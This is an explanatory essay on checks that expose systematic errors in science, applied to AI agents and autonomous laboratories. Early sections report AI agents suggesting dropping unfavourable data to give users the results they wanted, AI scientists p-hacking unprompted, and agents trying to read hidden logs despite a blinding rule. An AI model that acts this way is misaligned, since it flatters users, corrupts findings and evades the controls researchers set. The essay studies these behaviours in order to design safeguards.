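Psychologist MacCoun and physicist Perlmutter (2015) add that blinding exposes researchers to unexpected patterns that make them question their methods. They want researchers to use it much more widely (Stanford News, 2015). In a passage Christensen quotes, they write that a computer program typically hides the answer. This raises the question of who hides it from the program.

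### Can you blind software that reads everything?

AI agents need blinding at least as much as people do. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse comparisons between two versions of a product. When users wanted a positive result, the agent sometimes suggested dropping data from unfavourable days. This is *p-hacking*, trying different analyses until one looks significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites findings that AI scientists often do this without being told to.

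The usual defence is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* points out that this fails when a language model is the measuring instrument, for example when it judges from food diaries whether people ate less. A researcher can try out plans on the model in private and register the one that works. The paper proposes registering the plan for a model that nobody can run yet.

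Some agents already work under a blinding rule. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude analyse archived collider data. The agents are instructed not to open the region where a signal would appear until their analysis is ready. They then run the analysis on a random 10% of the data in that region, and the system stops until a person approves running it on the rest, asks for changes or ends the project.

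The approval step is a real barrier, but before approval only an instruction protects the data. LIGO's analysts also relied on a promise, but a person who broke it would have had to search 200,000 channels and risk their career. A program could do the search in minutes, perhaps without identifying it as cheating. ARIA's agents sometimes tried to read old logs when they could reach them. The agent should therefore have no access to hidden data, as in HEP-Ex-Bench, where the researchers run the finished program themselves.

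A model may also have learned the expected answer in training. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude a table of measurements on 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked it to choose the 20 best drug targets from the data alone. When the table showed the genes' names, the model ranked KRAS first for colorectal cancer and mentioned existing drugs, which were not in the table. When codes replaced the names, it ranked KRAS fifth. On average, using codes changed 16% of the top 20, but the model found the same number of targets with approved drugs either way. Part of that 16% may be variation between runs, but showing the names favoured famous genes over obscure ones with stronger data.

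Replacing names with codes does not always hide what is being studied. About 42% of colorectal tumours in the table had a mutation in KRAS, and that figure alone could be enough to identify the gene. Renaming also fails when the task itself reveals the object, as in measuring the boiling point of water. A secret offset still works in that case. If a separate computer has added the same unknown number to every reading, the model can't work out which analysis brings the result closer to 100 °C, even though its training data may have included that value.

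Software has an advantage over people here because developers can delete a copy that has seen the answer and start a new one. Moreno and colleagues start every reviewing agent with no memory of earlier work. They also withhold the project's checklists from one reviewer so that it judges the analysis as an outside referee would.

### Changing the order and the equipment

If a laboratory measures ten samples of an old material and then ten of a new one, anything that changes in between will look like a difference between the materials. If the instrument drifts upwards by 0.1 per run, for example, the new material will appear better by 1.0. If the laboratory runs the 20 samples in random order instead, the false difference is typically about 0.26 in a single experiment and averages zero over many. Repeating the order old, new, new, old cancels a steady drift completely, but it can fail when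 a fault comes and goes in the same rhythm, such as an air conditioner switching on and off. Random order is safer when nobody knows what the fault looks like.

The same reasoning applies to the people, robots and instruments that handle the samples. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of machines that wash the small plates in which biologists run tests. Some set the height of the suction needle from the type of plate, and others require the user to specify it. If a script leaves the height out, two machines can follow the same instructions and wash differently every time. If one machine washes all the treated plates and the other all the untreated ones, the difference in washing will look like an effect of the treatment. Swapping plates between the machines separates the effect of the machine from the effect of the treatment.

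Swapping does not reveal faults that affect every arrangement equally, such as a wrong reference value. It takes little time when a robot only has to pick up a different vial, but when the order involves a furnace, heating and cooling for every sample could take most of the day.

### A different method and a different laboratory

Measuring the same thing by a different physical principle can expose faults in an instrument's design, as NOAA's weighed cylinders did for its manometer. This requires a second instrument and somebody who understands it, and it works only if the two results are independent. Klein and Roodman describe four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 that used different techniques, agreed with each other, and were all about 17 km per second too low. A later study suggested that investigators keep looking for errors until their result is close to the accepted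 value and then stop. Shared physical errors could also explain the agreement. Either way, comparing two methods is safer if neither analyst knows the other's result.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes a *repeatable* result, which the same laboratory gets again on the same equipment, from a *reproducible* one, which still holds when conditions change. Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory changes conditions such as the building, staff and suppliers. Most autonomous laboratories test only repeatability. In *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), the team had its system repeat experiment 41 with identical settings and compared the two sets of scattering patterns, but left tests on different hardware for later.

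*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a second site runs the same procedure on reference samples that the first site has not used for development, reports every local change, and agrees with the first site's results within a margin that both set beforehand. If one site's uncertainty is 3 and the other's is 4, the difference between their results has a typical error of 5, so a margin of 10 would be reasonable. Without a preset margin, a team that finds a gap of 12 can easily decide that 12 is small. The paper adds that passing this test does not confirm the scientific claim. Two sites can agree because they run the same flawed procedure.

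### Did the instrument do it?

A laboratory should test other explanations of a reading, including an instrument fault, before it reports a discovery. The A-Lab's software failed to test whether known compounds could explain its X-ray patterns.

Suppose 600 readings are surprising enough to announce, 100 of them from real effects and 500 from faults. A test that 95% of real effects and 10% of faults pass would leave 95 real effects and 50 faults, so about a third of the remaining claims would still be wrong. A second test with the same pass rates that works in a different way would leave about 90 real effects and 5 faults. But if the second test only repeats the first on the same instrument, all 50 faults may remain.

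Listing possible explanations is easy, especially for a language model that has read about thousands of past failures, but testing each one takes time. LIGO's collaborations spent six months on the Big Dog. No test covers an explanation that nobody has thought of. Nobody at Parkes had a reason to test the effect of opening a microwave oven door until Petroff and colleagues saw emission at microwave-oven frequencies.

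### Keeping the raw readings and the settings

Storing raw data lets someone test a new explanation later and see which results to correct, as it did for NOAA's carbon dioxide records, but it does not expose a fault by itself.

Many instruments do not save enough data for such checks. Pinkard and Norlin, in *The missing data for intelligent scientific instruments*, say that most discard the commands, settings and intermediate images and keep only the final result. Published methods sections then condense weeks of decisions into a few paragraphs. Storing everything would be impractical, so laboratories have to choose what to keep, and they may discard the data channel that would have explained a puzzling result later.

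A notebook that the agent writes is a poor substitute for a log that the instruments write directly. The system built by Moreno and colleagues keeps a log that agents can add to but are not meant to rewrite, and it includes failed attempts and why they failed. An instrument log would be stronger evidence, but it could still leave out whatever has no sensor.

### Two samples, two instruments and one reference

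A short experiment shows how the checks build on each other. A laboratory has made coating A with an old recipe and coating B with a new one, and wants to know whether B is thicker. Both are really 100 micrometres thick.

Instrument P shines light into a coating and calculates the thickness from the delay. Its software assumes light travels at the same speed in coatings A and B, but light is slower in B, so P reads B 4 micrometres too thick. P also starts 2 micrometres too high and drifts up by 1 with each run. Instrument Q drags a fine needle over the coating's edge and always reads 3 too low. The reference is a piece of A's material with a certified thickness of 90 micrometres. This example ignores random error for now.

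| Run | Instrument and sample | Reading | What the laboratory can now conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P on A | 102 | A is about 102, if P is accurate |
| 2 | P on B | 107 | B seems 5 thicker than A |
| 3 | P on A again | 104 | P drifts by 1 per run, so B's lead is 4 |
| 4 | P on the reference | 95 | P now reads 5 too high, so A is 100 and B is 104 |
| 5 | Q on A | 97 | Q reads lower than P |
| 6 | Q on B | 97 | Q finds no difference, so P or Q responds to something besides thickness |
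| 7 | Q on the reference | 87 | Q reads 3 too low, so A and B are both 100 |

A laboratory that stopped after the second run would have reported an improvement of 5 micrometres. It could have measured A and then B on P a thousand more times and got the same 5 micrometres every time.

After seven runs, both instruments give 100 for A, but they disagree about B. The laboratory still can't tell which is right, because the reference is made of A's material and does not show how P responds to B. The laboratory could find out by measuring a certified piece of B's material, or by cutting through the coating and measuring its edge under a microscope, although cutting destroys the sample.

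Real readings have random error. If that error is 1 for each reading, the disagreement of 4 between the instruments has a typical error of about 1.9, so chance could just about explain it. Running the whole sequence four times, 28 runs in all, halves the error in the disagreement and makes it hard to attribute to chance.

This design could not reveal a wrong certificate, however many runs it included. If the reference were 88 micrometres thick instead of the certified 90, both instruments would give 102 for A, and their agreement would look reassuring. The comparison between A and B would be unaffected.

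### What do autonomous laboratories do now?

Today's autonomous laboratories do much of their checking before the experiment. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) announced AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's request into instructions for a chemistry robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, the language model checks its own plan against a checklist that covers units, timing and transfers between plates, and can repeat this several times. Checks with a specific list were better at catching errors of procedure, while open-ended checks were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps.

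PNNL says that AutoLabs translated all five of its test experiments successfully. Rock-Torcivia is more cautious, reporting that the most complex experiment caused occasional problems and that the robot physically carried out only two of the five. A trained engineer working with AutoLabs got much better results than the system did alone, but users without that training made its results worse by answering its questions. Even the engineer missed some errors, including an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. These results come from one laboratory with one robot.

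These self-checks can stop a robot from putting a cap on the wrong plate, but they don't check instrument readings, so they would not detect that a balance reads 20 g too high.

Several groups have proposed further tests. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes deliberately adding noise to measurements, misplacing equipment, simulating overheating and replacing one device with another to see how the system copes. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), which covers laboratories that handle tiny streams of fluid, proposes that researchers publish a digital fingerprint of their plan before downloading any data, so that nobody could change the plan unnoticed. They would hold back all the data from one laboratory or type of device, test on it once, and publish the result whatever it showed. Nobody has yet made the comparison between laboratories that the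 paper calls for. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that laboratories designed to run unattended are still poor at recovering from faults.

Formal standards cover parts of the problem. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard, requires testing and calibration laboratories to monitor the validity of their results, for instance with reference materials and comparisons with other laboratories. SiLA 2 gives instruments from different makers a common way to exchange commands and data. Neither includes a way to test an AI's conclusions. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year plan from researchers in the field, lists an ongoing NIST project to develop standards for modular, autonomous laboratories.

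### Could machines check themselves better than people do?

There is a good case that AI systems could be more reliable scientists than people. People skip reference runs when they are busy, measure samples in whatever order is convenient and forget to write down that they moved a cable. A robot can measure a reference at any hour, randomize the order of every batch and record each setting with the time. The analyser at Mauna Loa already measures its reference gas automatically every hour. Automation also leaves room for more checks. PNNL estimates that its robot allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as people could do by hand. If a laboratory with five times the capacity used half of it for checks, it would still run two and a half times as many experiments as before.

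These are reasons to expect better control of drift, ordering mistakes and missing records, but they do little about a fault that every machine shares. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision", and that one software defect can make several laboratories reproduce the same false result.

Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of a fault that gives the wrong answer. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, and comparing their results will reveal any that disagree. If they all share the component that might be faulty, there is a 10% chance that they all agree on the wrong answer. Each laboratory is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second case reproducing a result adds no evidence.

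This kind of sharing has already begun. AutoLabs runs on an OpenAI model, and so did the protein experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks. A company that sells complete robotic laboratories will naturally sell the same instruments and analysis program to all its customers. Using a model from another supplier to check the interpretation would help, though less than it seems, because different models are trained on much of the same scientific literature. If that literature contains a wrong melting point, they may all accept a measurement that agrees with it.

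A group of laboratories can limit the problem if some deliberately use different instruments, reference materials and software, and if all of them list the versions each result depended on. This makes the work more expensive and the data less tidy, but it is probably worth the money for claims that many others will build on.

### Which checks expose which faults?

The table assumes that a laboratory carries out each check properly. Even then, every fault can be missed by at least one check that looks relevant to it.

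| Fault | Checks likely to expose it | Checks it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument reads 10% too high | Reference material, different method | Negative control, random order, blind analysis |
| An instrument drifts | Reference material on a schedule, random order | One calibration at the start |
| Something in the sample disturbs the reading | Spiked sample, different method | Reference material unlike the sample |
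| Contamination, or an analysis that creates its own signal | Negative control, null test | Reference material, hidden test signal |
| A filter throws away real signals | Hidden test signal | Negative control |
| A person or agent steers towards the expected result | Blind analysis, hidden test signal | Reference material whose value the analyst knows |
| Nobody has considered a known explanation | Test of rival explanations, different method | Repeated measurement with the same software |
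| The reference value is wrong | A method with its own standard | Any comparison between instruments that use that reference |
| Many laboratories share faulty software | A laboratory with different software | Comparison between the laboratories that share it |
| A fault comes to light years later | Raw readings and settings, which show what it affected | Summaries written by the agent |
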